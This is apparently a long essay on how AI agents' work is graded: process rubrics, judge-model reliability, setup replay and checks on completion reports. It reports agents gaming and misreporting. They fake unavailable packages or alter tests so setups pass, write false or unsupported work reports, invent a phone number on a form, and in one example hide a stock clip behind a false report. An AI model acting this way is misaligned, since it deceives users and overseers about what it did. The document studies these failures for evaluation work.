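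Wu and colleagues report that their double threshold "filters 21.2% of lucky passes". This most likely means that 21.2% of the runs with a passing task score had a process score below 0.60. In one of these runs, the agent spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches and got a process score of 0.38, but its task score was perfect. The 20 models in this part of the test have average process scores between 0.45 and 0.67, so a threshold of 0.55 or 0.65 could give a very different percentage. A low process score also doesn't prove that a correct answer was lucky. A better test of luck would be whether the same agent fails more often when it repeats those tasks.

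Verification was the weakest of the four dimensions. The typical model scored between 0.4 and 0.7 on it, while the best models scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on goal alignment and use of information. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents are systematically bad at checking their own work. This is plausible, but the scores may partly reflect a scoring default. In the fish-bag run, the first five turns all received 0.5 for verification, which Wu and colleagues describe as the default for turns before the last one. If the judge used that default widely, it would pull every model's average towards 0.5, however well the model checked its final answer. It could also explain why verification scores hardly changed between easy and hard tasks.

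### Grading how far the agent got

An evaluator can also grade checkpoints instead of actions. For *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each of 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a program that analyses climate data or reproducing an experiment from a paper. Each task has $K$ subtasks, and a program gives subtask $k$ a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1. The reward for the task is the weighted average of these scores,

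$$R = \frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K},$$

where the weights $w_k$ are equal unless the final goal deserves more. Some subtasks are pass or fail, such as whether all the tests run without errors. Others allow partial credit, for example for a reproduced measurement that is close to the published one. A task counts as solved if $R$ is at least 0.95, or exactly 1 under the strict standard.

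$R$ is an outcome score with partial credit, although Li and colleagues present it as a way to reward intermediate progress. The grading program runs only once, at the end, and examines the files and software that the agent left behind. Two agents that leave the same files therefore get the same reward, even if one worked far more carefully.

The partial credit is useful because these tasks are hard. In 782 runs by 17 models, the agents solved the task 50 times and achieved almost nothing 241 times. The other 491 fell in between, and a pass-or-fail test would have counted all of them as failures. Kimi K2.6 solved no tasks, but it came close on five and scored 0.94 on one of them.

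A later version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to grading the process. It has 77 tasks with a three-hour limit and grades the work every 30 minutes. The average reward rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end. In 65 runs, however, the final reward was more than 0.05 below its level at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can undo earlier progress. A single final grade would not distinguish these runs from runs that never scored higher.

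The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 37 of the 77 tasks and had an average reward of 0.69. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 and averaged 0.67. Hunyuan hy4 came fourth under the three-hour time limit but would have come ninth under a one-hour limit, largely because it takes more than two minutes per step. It is a Tencent model, and several of the benchmark's creators work at Tencent, although they report both rankings.

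In 30 of the tasks, the agent has to rebuild a scientific or engineering program from examples of its behaviour. The average score on these tasks was 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with a six-stage scale. Li and colleagues take the gap as evidence that pass-or-fail grading discards a lot of progress. It probably does, but the size of the gap depends on how many points the early stages are worth, so a score of 0.653 doesn't mean the agents did two-thirds of the work.

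They also analysed the commands in 1,135 runs. When two models attempted the same task, on average only 3% of their exact commands were the same, which supports the case against grading a fixed sequence of actions. Successful runs tended to contain more file edits and fewer repeated commands. But among 800 runs that used the full three hours and still failed, these statistics did not reliably show which agents had got further, so at least among failed runs, simple counts of actions are a poor substitute for checking what an agent achieved.

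In the new version, when an agent declares that it has finished, the harness checks the work and resumes the run if it isn't good enough. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first such claim after seven minutes, and it made an average of 24 claims in each task it never solved. From each rejection, the agent learns that something is still wrong, which a user might not be able to tell it. In the original version, an agent that stopped too early was not resumed. Li and colleagues found 14 runs in which the agent stopped with a reward of at least 0.75 and time remaining.

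### Combining criteria into one score

Even within a single score, an evaluator has to decide how to combine the parts. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 long web tasks with about six criteria each and reported the results in two ways. Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the criteria on average, but met all of them in 44.5% of the tasks. If its failures had been spread at random, it would have met all the criteria in about 10% of the tasks. Readers therefore need both percentages to see that its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

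The average suits a user who can use partial work, such as a travel plan missing one hotel. Requiring every criterion to be met makes more sense when one omission ruins the result. However, this requirement makes a task harder to pass as the rubric gets longer, so an evaluator who splits one criterion into three may lower the success rate without changing the task.

Jang and colleagues also divide the rubric score by the number of steps to measure efficiency. By this measure GPT-5.4 came first with 1.15% per step, and the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini (1.12%) beat Claude Opus 4.6 (1.06%). Yet GPT-5.4-mini met all the criteria in only 10.5% of the tasks. Dividing by steps favours an agent that meets a few easy criteria and then stops. It also lowers the score of an agent that takes an extra step to check its work, unless the check leads it to meet another criterion.

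### Scoring the two trailers

For the trailer task, suppose that an evaluator writes this process rubric:

| Criterion | Maximum | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the renderer and tests it | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Plans the film in a storyboard | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Builds six scenes | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Inspects the first cut and repairs its faults | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Reports the work accurately | 3 | 3 | 0 |
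| Total | 20 | 19 | 8 |

Run A gets a process score of 0.95 and run B gets 0.40. Suppose also that viewers who see only the videos give outcome scores of 0.40 to run A, because it is dull, and 0.80 to run B. The evaluator could combine the scores in several ways:

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report both scores separately | 0.95 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.80 | No winner |
| Average with equal weights | 0.675 | 0.60 | A wins |
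| Average with 70% for the outcome | 0.565 | 0.68 | B wins |
| Multiply the scores | 0.38 | 0.32 | A wins |
| Require a process score of 0.5, then use the outcome score | 0.40 | Rejected | A wins |
| Require 0.5 on both scores | Rejected | Rejected | Both fail |

The agents did the same work in every row. Only the evaluator's priorities changed.

Rosset and colleagues chose to report the process and outcome scores separately for the Universal Verifier. The evaluator then doesn't have to decide how to weigh process against outcome, but anyone choosing between agents still does. Separate scores are also informative only if each is graded independently of the other. When Rosset and colleagues let an AI agent improve the verifier, one change the agent kept was to show the process score to the judge that decides the outcome. This might make the outcome label more accurate, but it could also make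 the two scores agree more often than they should.

A **weighted average** lets a strength in one score make up for a weakness in the other at a fixed rate. If the outcome has 70% of the weight, a gain of 0.1 in the outcome score is worth as much as a gain of about 0.23 in the process score. For the trailers, run B wins if the outcome has more than about 58% of the weight. Someone who buys a single trailer and will never use the agent again might reasonably give the outcome more weight than that. But an average can let an attractive video make up for a false report, which many users would not accept whatever the weights.

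The stated weights can be misleading if one score varies more than the other. If almost every agent gets a process score between 0.6 and 0.7, while outcome scores range from 0 to 1, the outcome score will determine nearly every comparison even with equal weights.

Taking the **product** of the two scores favours balanced runs. A run with 0.6 on both gets 0.36, while a run with 1.0 on one and 0.3 on the other gets only 0.30, although its average is higher. An evaluator who multiplies the scores treats an excellent process as worth little without a decent result, and vice versa. ClawTrack similarly multiplies by goal alignment when it scores single turns.

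With a **gate**, a high score on one measure cannot make up for a score below the minimum on the other. A process gate rejects run B no matter how attractive the video is. All process scores above the minimum are treated the same, so 0.51 is as good as 0.99. The evaluator must also choose which score to gate on, since an outcome gate at 0.5 would reject run A and accept run B.

Gates are easiest to defend for serious harm, but even then evaluators have to decide what counts as harm. In one ClawTrack task, the user asks the agent to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. The agent is supposed to list the items and ask for confirmation first, and it gets a task score of zero if it deletes them straight away. Some users would appreciate the caution, but others would be annoyed at having to confirm what they had just asked for. Under the Universal Verifier's rules, by contrast, an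 agent fails on both scores if it stops before a purchase or similar commitment that the user had already given it explicit permission to make.

**Double threshold.** Wu and colleagues use this rule in ClawTrack, with limits of 0.75 for the task and 0.60 for the process. Both trailers would also fail under those limits. The rule is useful for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to use at all, but less useful for comparing agents that fail. Run A in the table above falls short by 0.1 on one score, but it gets the same result as a run that delivered nothing.

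All these calculations use the viewers' score of 0.80 for run B, but the viewers didn't know about the stock clip. The Universal Verifier was built for web tasks, but under its rules run B would probably fail on outcome as well, because of the clip and the false report. Run A would probably pass on both scores, because its agent delivered the trailer the user asked for and a yes-or-no label can't record that the trailer is dull. Run A would then win easily, but only because the scores would no longer measure which trailer was better to watch.

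## How reliable are process grades?

One imagined evaluator gave run A a process score of 0.95 and run B a score of 0.40. A second evaluator using the same rubric might give run B a point for changing the colours, or take one from run A for its plain storyboard. If the two evaluators' scores differ much, the process score depends on who grades the run as well as on how the agent worked.

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two graders agree with how often they would agree by chance, given the share of runs each one passes. A kappa of 1 means that they always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

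$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two graders agree on 80 of 100 runs and each passes 70. They would agree by chance on $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of the runs, so kappa is $(0.80 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58) = 0.52$. If each passed 90 runs, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of −0.11.

Percent agreement can therefore make a careless judge look reliable. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a test set of 100 personal-assistant runs in which people judged 2,586 rubric criteria and marked roughly 30% as unmet. A judge model that marked every criterion as met without reading the runs would agree with those people about 70% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

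### How often people agree

The most direct evidence on human graders comes from CUAVerifierBench, a set of labelled runs that Rosset and colleagues built to test their Universal Verifier. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and at least two outside annotators supplied by the company Browserbase graded each of another 106. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser.

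The outside annotators worked in two stages. They first saw the request, the trajectory and the verifier's rubric without its scores. They judged whether the outcome and the process were successful, and they also gave the run a rubric score. Then they saw the verifier's scores and reasoning and could change their judgments. On the 103 tasks with two graders, they agreed as follows:

| Stage | Outcome disagreements | Outcome kappa | Process disagreements | Process kappa |
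|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the verifier's reasoning | 21 | 0.57 | 28 | 0.45 |
| After seeing it | 18 | 0.53 | 28 | 0.40 |

The process kappa of 0.45 comes from the annotators' direct pass-or-fail judgments. Using their rubric scores instead, with a pass mark of 0.8, lowers kappa to 0.36. Two annotators' scores for the same run differed by 0.21 on average, so a run that scores 0.77 could easily have passed with another grader.

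Rosset and colleagues conclude that grading the process is inherently more subjective than grading the outcome. That is plausible, but the difference in the first stage is only seven tasks. With a sample this small, each kappa could be off by about 0.17. The annotators also shared a rubric, and they would probably have agreed less if each had first decided what good work on the task looked like.

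The outcome kappa fell even though the annotators disagreed on fewer tasks after seeing the verifier's reasoning. It probably fell because they had become stricter. Of the 34 outcome judgments they changed, 31 went from success to failure. When two annotators both grade most runs as failures, they agree more often by chance. The published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 53% to 63%, enough to lower kappa despite the three extra agreements.

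### Does the verifier match people?

The Universal Verifier's agreement with the outside annotators' combined labels has a kappa of 0.58 on outcome and 0.43 on process. Based on these scores, Rosset and colleagues say that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

The process comparison is fair because the annotators gave their rubric scores before they saw the verifier's. The outcome comparison, however, uses labels they gave afterwards. The verifier's kappa against their original outcome labels is 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two people. It marked 62% of the runs that the annotators had first considered successful as failures.

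Many of those failures seem to have been real. One annotator had passed a run in which the agent looked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set all the right filters, but the results showed a cheaper car than the one it chose. The annotator wrote that the final choice had seemed right because the work looked methodical.

Some annotators may also have deferred to a detailed explanation. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because no annotator saw a deliberately wrong verdict or reviewed the work a second time without seeing a verdict. Evaluators who want human labels as an independent check should collect them before annotators see the judge model's output.

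The verifier did better on the 140 runs with in-house labels, with a kappa of 0.64 on outcome and 0.59 on process. But Rosset and colleagues used those runs to develop the verifier, so the outside labels are the better test.

### From lenient judges to strict ones

Judge models used to be too generous. For AgentRewardBench, a 2025 test, Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 web runs by four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Rosset and colleagues' summary, no judge model exceeded 70% precision, so the experts considered at least 30% of the runs that each judge called successful to be failures. The experts agreed with each other 89.3% of the time.

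Even those expert labels are open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 runs that the original annotators had labelled successful, and the expert rejected 8 of them. In one of those 8, the agent was asked to find the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose a phone screenshot.

Newer models tend to err in the other direction, by rejecting successful runs. Running on GPT-4o, an older judge from the WebVoyager benchmark passed 45% of the failed runs in the in-house set and rejected 24% of the successful ones. When Rosset and colleagues changed only the model, to GPT-5.2, the judge passed 10% of the failures but rejected 44% of the successes. The Universal Verifier passed 1% of the failures and rejected 32% of the successes. This strictness is useful when a false pass would be harmful, such as when a company is deciding whether to trust an agent with purchases,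 but it also makes agents look worse than people would judge them to be.

### When judge models agree with each other

Human labels are expensive, so researchers also check whether different judge models give similar scores. Wu and colleagues regraded the same ClawTrack runs with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models. The correlation between two judges' scores averaged 0.81, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The two Gemini models' scores had the highest correlation, at 0.87. Wu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the scores are determined by the rubrics rather than by the judges' own biases.

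Comparing the four judges shows that the choice of judge matters less than one might fear, but not that the scores are right. All four applied the same rubrics, most of them written by Claude Opus 4.8, and if a rubric rewards the wrong behaviour, every judge that follows it will too. Similar training data may also have given the judges similar habits, such as trusting a confident report.

A correlation also doesn't show whether one judge gives lower scores overall than another. If one judge scored every run exactly 0.1 lower than another, their scores would correlate perfectly. But with a pass mark of 0.70, the stricter judge would fail every run that the other scored at least 0.70 but below 0.80. Many models average close to ClawTrack's process threshold, so a small difference between judges could change many results.

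Wu and colleagues compared the judge with people on 50 turns from 25 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's grades had a correlation of 0.91 and a kappa of 0.85 with the average of three experts' grades. This agreement is far higher than the 0.36 to 0.45 between human graders of web tasks, perhaps partly because averaging three people's grades removes some of their individual noise. The rubrics are also much more specific. For each grade they list observable actions, such as printing the number of rows after joining two tables, and two people can easily agree on whether the agent did that.

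But specific rubrics make it more likely that a good agent loses points for working differently. The same finance rubric puts a web search in the lowest band for goal alignment, because the files are on the agent's own machine. That low grade will usually be right, but one of the discrepancies in the task is a payment that a bank may have partly held back, and an agent might sensibly look up how such holdbacks work. All the judges could agree on a low grade for that turn, and the experts might too, since they used the same rubric.

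### Where judges go wrong

A judge can miss the decisive moment in a long run, so the Universal Verifier selects screenshots separately for each criterion. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that searches for evidence itself. It makes tens of tool calls and model calls per run, roughly ten times the work of a judge that reads everything in one call. If the recording holds no evidence about a requirement, the verifier gives no verdict.

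Abstaining is more honest than guessing, but the evaluator still has to decide how to score an abstention. Counting it as a failure penalises the agent for a gap in the recording, while leaving it out could favour agents whose mistakes weren't recorded.

The WebVoyager judge reads the agent's final answer and the screenshots but not the full list of actions, so a false claim in the answer can mislead it. WebJudge, also an older judge, ignores the final answer for this reason, but it may then miss cases where the agent finds the information and doesn't report it. In one run from the annotation study, the agent opened the right page and extracted the names of the Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave the user the list.

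Human graders also accept plausible claims without evidence. The annotator who had passed the Porsche run also accepted an agent's list of services at a UPS pick-up point because they sounded like normal UPS services, although none of them appeared in the screenshots.

**Minor faults.** Early in its development, the Universal Verifier failed runs over minor faults, such as an agent's unsupported remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. Its developer added a general rule to separate these from serious failures, and rules of this kind produced some of the largest gains in agreement with people. But someone has to decide which faults are minor. In a video task, one judge might treat a skipped test render as trivial, while another might consider it the most important mistake in the run.

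The same judge can give different verdicts on the same run. The Universal Verifier's outcome kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with identical prompts. When an AI agent was trying to improve the verifier, a repeat with no changes showed that one apparent gain was partly luck. An evaluator who compares two agents using a single pass of a judge model could mistake this variation for a difference in skill.

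### Testing the rubric itself

A consistent judge will still give bad grades if the rubric is bad. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the grading of spreadsheets. It grades finished files rather than trajectories, but the problem applies to both.

In their invented example, a user asks for a column of totals on one sheet and wants the other sheets left alone. A rubric requires that the column exists, that the totals are correct and that no other sheet has changed. It looks complete until someone compares three attempts:

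- One agent enters formulas.
- Another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, which won't update when the sales figures change. The rubric gives it the same score as the first.
- A third enters formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet. Whether it passes depends on whether the judge counts a new style as a change.

*RubricCraft* checks a rubric for faults by comparing several attempts at the same task. A criterion may be unfair if good attempts keep failing it, and the rubric is incomplete if attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers. A criterion may be too vague if a judge grades the same attempt twice and reaches different verdicts. A criterion that every attempt passes may be useless, though it is worth keeping if it protects against something serious, such as deleting the user's files.

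An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether a change to the rubric improved it. As Hasanbeig and colleagues point out, higher scores after a revision may only mean that grading became easier, and lower scores that it became stricter. Suppose the evaluator of the two trailers adds a criterion for checking the sound, and run B drops from 0.40 to 0.35. The gap between the runs is wider, but the evaluator still doesn't know whether the rubric measures good work. Finding out takes evidence from outside the rubric, such as an expert's verdict or a test.

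Hasanbeig and colleagues had reference solutions for their 259 spreadsheet tasks. They compared their new rubrics with simple ones that the same model had written from the request and the original file. One judge model applied both kinds to the work of three agents. It passed 29.5% of the wrong spreadsheets with the new rubrics and 42.6% with the simple ones. Of the 190 spreadsheets that the benchmark's own program accepted, it failed none with the new rubrics and 2.6% with the simple ones.

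The comparison slightly favored the new rubrics, because only the model that wrote them could see how the reference solution differed from the original file. The first drafts also did about as well as the repaired versions, so most of the gain came from how the model wrote the rubrics and from seeing the reference solution, rather than from the repairs. Someone evaluating a trailer would have no reference solution to give the model.

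Comparing attempts did help find errors in the answers. When Hasanbeig and colleagues used attempts from three families of models, the method repaired 20 rubrics that had passed a check against a single attempt. AI reviewers examined 19 of these repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric and 4 made it worse. They also found that the reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. But some of the bad repairs came from accepting a mistake that all three models had made, so agreement between models can suggest where to look for errors but doesn't show that an answer is correct.

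The form of the evidence also mattered. The agents' spreadsheets had been saved without computed values. After Hasanbeig and colleagues recalculated the files before grading, the judge changed its verdicts about half as often when it graded the same work again, and about a third of its false passes disappeared. The equivalent in a trajectory would be a log that records a command but not its output.

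Grading programs need the same scrutiny as rubrics. *Who Grades the Graders?* (September 2026), a post from Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, examines the design of verifiers for computer-use agents. According to the post, benchmarks such as OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam rely on programmed checks to decide whether an agent can do professional work, including 3D diagrams and financial memos. The spreadsheet study shows how such a check can go wrong. In an audit of a leveraged buyout, the user wanted fixed numbers replaced with formulas where appropriate. The agent linked one cell to another with the same value, 0.053. The benchmark's program marked the task as failed because of mismatches in cells that it required to stay the same, including that one.

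A process rubric is harder to test than any of these, because a good agent doesn't have to match a reference trajectory. Evaluators usually compare the rubric's grades with human grades on a sample of runs instead. If the human graders' kappa with each other is around 0.4, this comparison can expose a very bad rubric but can hardly distinguish between two reasonable ones.

### Reading a few runs closely

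Evaluators can also skip the rubric and have people study the full record of one or a few runs. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* and try it in a project called CRUX. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had its own Mac environment, an email account and the developer accounts it needed.

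An AI agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details it had received earlier.

An outcome grade would record that the app was published. The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form. It had asked for help with the login details, so it could have asked for a number too. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed, since they had told the agent that it would be judged on avoidable requests for human help. A rubric that only counted such requests would have scored the agent higher for inventing a number than for asking for one.

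The logs also showed the agent saving money without being asked. While it waited for Apple, it began handing the status checks to smaller helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. A rubric written in advance would probably have had no criterion for either behaviour.

Kapoor and colleagues also inspected the app and found that its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors. Apple's approval was therefore a weak test of quality, and this time the faults were visible in the finished product.

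The trade-off for this depth is that there was only one run, which shows that an agent can publish an app but not how often it would succeed or invent personal details. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank models, because the same agent may vary more from one attempt to the next than two different agents do. A single run also gives little idea of how often two readers would agree. The count of one avoidable intervention depends on treating the crash as a fault of the software around the model, which the researchers call a judgment call.

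The run cost about $1,000 in model fees. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25, and almost all the rest paid for checking on Apple's review, much of which a better harness could have avoided. Setting up the environment took another $50 and eight hours of human work. For most evaluators, expert readers would be the larger expense. Records of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than a person can read, so even close reading relies on software that picks out passages and can miss things.

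Reading logs closely is most useful for finding out what to grade. After the App Store test, an evaluator could add a criterion that every personal detail in a form must come from the user, and have a judge model apply it to hundreds of runs. Applying it takes little judgment about style or method, so people could check the judge model's verdicts with reasonable confidence. The criterion would not catch other kinds of unexpected behaviour, so someone would still have to read the logs to find those.

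Process grades can also come too late. Nobody noticed the phone number until a later review of the logs. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch the first and raise an alarm during the run. That agent would also be a judge model, and it would have to judge the work before seeing how the run ended.

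## How are setup, tool installation and completion claims checked?

Human graders of web tasks agreed only moderately on whether an agent had worked well. Setup and completion claims, at the start and end of a run, leave less room for disagreement because an evaluator can check them without judging the quality of the result. If the task is to make a trailer, for example, the evaluator can check whether the renderer produces a frame and whether the six scenes the agent reported exist.

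### Rebuilding the setup from scratch

After an hour of trial and error, an agent may have a working setup that depends on steps it never recorded, such as installing a package by hand or starting a background program. Anyone who follows its instructions on another machine will then get an error.

Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, test for this by destroying the machine. In each of their 136 tasks, an agent has to get an application running as a service, for example by packaging it, connecting it to its database or setting up monitoring. It receives a request written in a customer's voice, a specification and an environment where it can try things out. When the agent submits its work or reaches a limit, the grading program does the following:

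1. It collects only the files that the task lists for grading, such as configuration files.
2. It destroys the environment in which the agent worked.
3. It copies the files into a clean environment and deploys the application from them.
4. It runs checks that the agent has never seen.

Suppose the service needs a database password, and the agent supplies it by typing a command into the running system. The service now works and would pass a check of the live environment. But the files don't include a way for a new system to get the password, so the rebuilt service can't reach its database. This test is fair because the request includes a warning that the files will have to work in a fresh environment.

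The checks cover whether the application builds ($b$), whether it starts and stays up ($r$), whether it behaves correctly ($e$) and whether it follows the other rules in the specification ($c$), such as a ban on plain-text passwords. Each value is 1 if every check of that kind passes and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$s = 0.25\,(b + br + bre + brc).$$

A service that builds but keeps crashing scores 0.25, and only a score of 1 counts as solved. Partial scores are easy to misread because, in the 70 tasks where the agent has to repair a broken deployment, returning the broken files unchanged scores 0.42 on average. The other 66 tasks require a new deployment.

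| Model | Solved, all tasks | New deployments | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 75.0% | 62.1% | 87.1% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 72.8% | 57.6% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69.9% | 59.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.9% | 50.0% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2% | 42.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 63.2% | 51.5% | 74.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 52.9% | 36.4% | 68.6% |

Each model tried each task once, so the gap between the top two could easily be chance. The strongest models of 2026 are missing from the table. In a separate trial on earlier versions of 12 selected tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 11.

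Agents submitted their work in 719 runs, and 203 of these (about 28%) failed, out of 313 failures in total. In another 226 runs the agent reached a step or time limit before submitting, and 123 of these (54%) passed anyway. An agent's decision to stop is therefore a rather poor guide to whether its setup works.

Ding and colleagues don't report how many of the failed setups had worked in the live environment. *BenchMeUp* (2026), which describes agents that build software benchmarks, gives some idea of how common this is. In 108 of 198 cases, a stage that had worked in the agent's own environment failed in a fresh one, usually because it relied on something the agent had installed or left behind.

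Replay still checks only the outcome of the setup. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2025) criticises most setup benchmarks for relying on such checks, because testing whether everything runs at the end doesn't show where or why the setup failed. FDE-Bench's four kinds of check partly address this objection because they distinguish a failed build from a service that doesn't stay up.

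The trailer task may not need a replay. If the user wants to change a scene later, the agent should leave a script that rebuilds the renderer. If the user only wants the video, an unrecorded installation does them no harm, and deducting points for it would be unfair unless the request asked for a setup that others could reproduce.

### What should a rubric credit in tool installation?

The installed tool has to work, and a shallow test won't show that it does. Repo2Run, an agent that sets up software projects, accepts a setup once it can find the project's tests, without running them. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, cites a comparison in which 90% of projects passed a check that looked for missing packages in the code, but only 38% passed when a program tried to load the packages. For the trailer, having the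 renderer print its version number is a shallow test. A better test is to render a frame with the lighting and textures that the storyboard needs.

**Choice of tool.** A rubric should accept any renderer that can produce the planned scenes on the agent's machine in the time available. FDE-Bench takes this approach by letting the agent decide every detail that the specification doesn't mention.

Recovery from a failed installation deserves credit, but it should be scored only in runs where an installation failed. Otherwise an agent that chose well the first time would score below one that failed and then recovered. The repair should also outlast the session if someone will need the setup again. *HerAgent* (2026) presents a harness that undoes the whole stage where setup failed, writes the successful repair into the setup file and reruns the file from a clean start.

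The agent also needs permission to install software. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) explicitly tells agents that they are "allowed and expected" to install whatever is missing. A user who asks for an animation on a machine with no graphics software has implicitly agreed to the agent installing a free renderer, but hardly to it buying a licence or switching off a security setting. The rubric should include these limits before anyone grades a run.

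The most serious problem is agents faking tools they can't get. Matter built four small software projects that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it was on a private company server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a stand-in for the package or altered the tests. With no rule against this, the setup agent SetupX, running on Qwen3.5-Plus, did so in all 16 runs. When its prompt included such a rule, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs. The harness recorded most of the fabricated setups as successes.

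Matter then built a simpler agent and gave it a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. The agent fabricated nothing in 16 runs. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an evaluator should check whether the harness lets an agent report failure before blaming the model for not reporting it.

Matter counted a run as fabricated whenever the tests passed, whether or not the agent admitted what it had done. A rubric should distinguish agents that admit it from agents that don't. Programmers often use stand-ins, and a clearly labeled one lets the user get on with other work. The judge instructions in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) fail substitutions unless the task permits them. That is reasonable for an outcome score, but the process score should still give an agent credit for disclosing the substitution. Run B would get no such credit, because its report didn't mention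 the stock clip.

### Faults in the environment

Evaluators normally have to work out whether a setup failed because of the agent or the environment, but in Matter's projects, everyone except the agent knew that the package was unavailable.

Graders can check the setup by first running a known good solution in the same environment. Ding and colleagues exclude a task from their results if its reference solution stops working or the checking program crashes, because every model's failure on it is then meaningless. Three tasks in the first version had these problems. One reference solution had lost a setting it needed, and a bug crashed the checks for the other two tasks. After the repair, six of the seven models solved the task with the missing setting, but none solved the other two.

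Failures caused by bad instructions are harder to classify. In one task, the description of the grading procedure didn't mention that the grader downloads the packaged application. Three models solved the task anyway, but Claude-Sonnet-5 failed at the download step. Ding and colleagues attribute the failure to the faulty description but still count it, because the task was possible. Excluding the task would change every model's success rate by less than one percentage point. A process score should probably be more forgiving here, because the agent could not have known about the step.

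A reference solution also won't reveal a temporary fault, such as a download server that was down for ten minutes during one run. To detect one, the evaluator needs a log recorded outside the agent. FDE-Bench records the agent's network requests, and such a record can help show whether the agent requested a real package and got no response, or misspelled the name. If the server didn't respond, the agent wouldn't lose process points under the Universal Verifier's rule on uncontrollable obstacles, and the grader could assess what the agent did next.

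### Matching the report to the evidence

At the end of a run, the agent usually writes a report that contains several claims. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, check such claims one at a time against the records from before the report. The evidence has to concern the same object, version and conditions as the claim, and many false claims fail on this point even though the agent did real work:

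| Claim | Evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| The to-do list grew from 6 items to 14 | List of files | There were 10 |
| A code check came back "all clean" | Output of the check | The agent had kept only a line confirming that the check ran |
| The new version is "deployed and healthy" | Version number in the health check | The healthy version was the old one |
| A requested code change is "done" | The request on the project's website | The agent had sent the work to a different place |

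If the agent claims it built and rendered six scenes for the trailer, there should be six scene files and a render log for each. The grader can read the video's length from the file. If the agent says it checked the final cut, the trajectory should show it looking at frames from the last export, not just an earlier one.

Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and 162 of them (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that found 87% of these claims and was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%. The detector's real performance may be somewhat lower, since the researchers warn that their annotations may share its errors. All the sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to have their sessions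 logged.

Judges that rely on the agent's own words do much worse. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether five judge models could tell false successes from real ones in customer-service runs on τ²-bench. Given a randomly chosen false success and a randomly chosen real one, no combination of judge and prompt had more than a 0.65 probability of rating the false one as more suspicious, and guessing would give 0.5. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old, and newer models may do better.

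A simple precaution is to hide the agent's report from the judge. In *StateAct* (2026), the judge making the final check receives only the task and access to the machine. It has to find the requested file itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. This makes it hard for a persuasive report to influence the verdict. But the judge then can't grade the report's honesty, so the evaluator needs to separately compare the report with what the judge found.

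The harness in *StructAgent* (2026), like the one in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, checks completion claims during the run. In one example, an agent had to fill in 21 conference cities in a spreadsheet and claimed to have finished after 8. The harness kept the task open until all 21 were filled in.

### ThinkingBox: checking the records, twenty times

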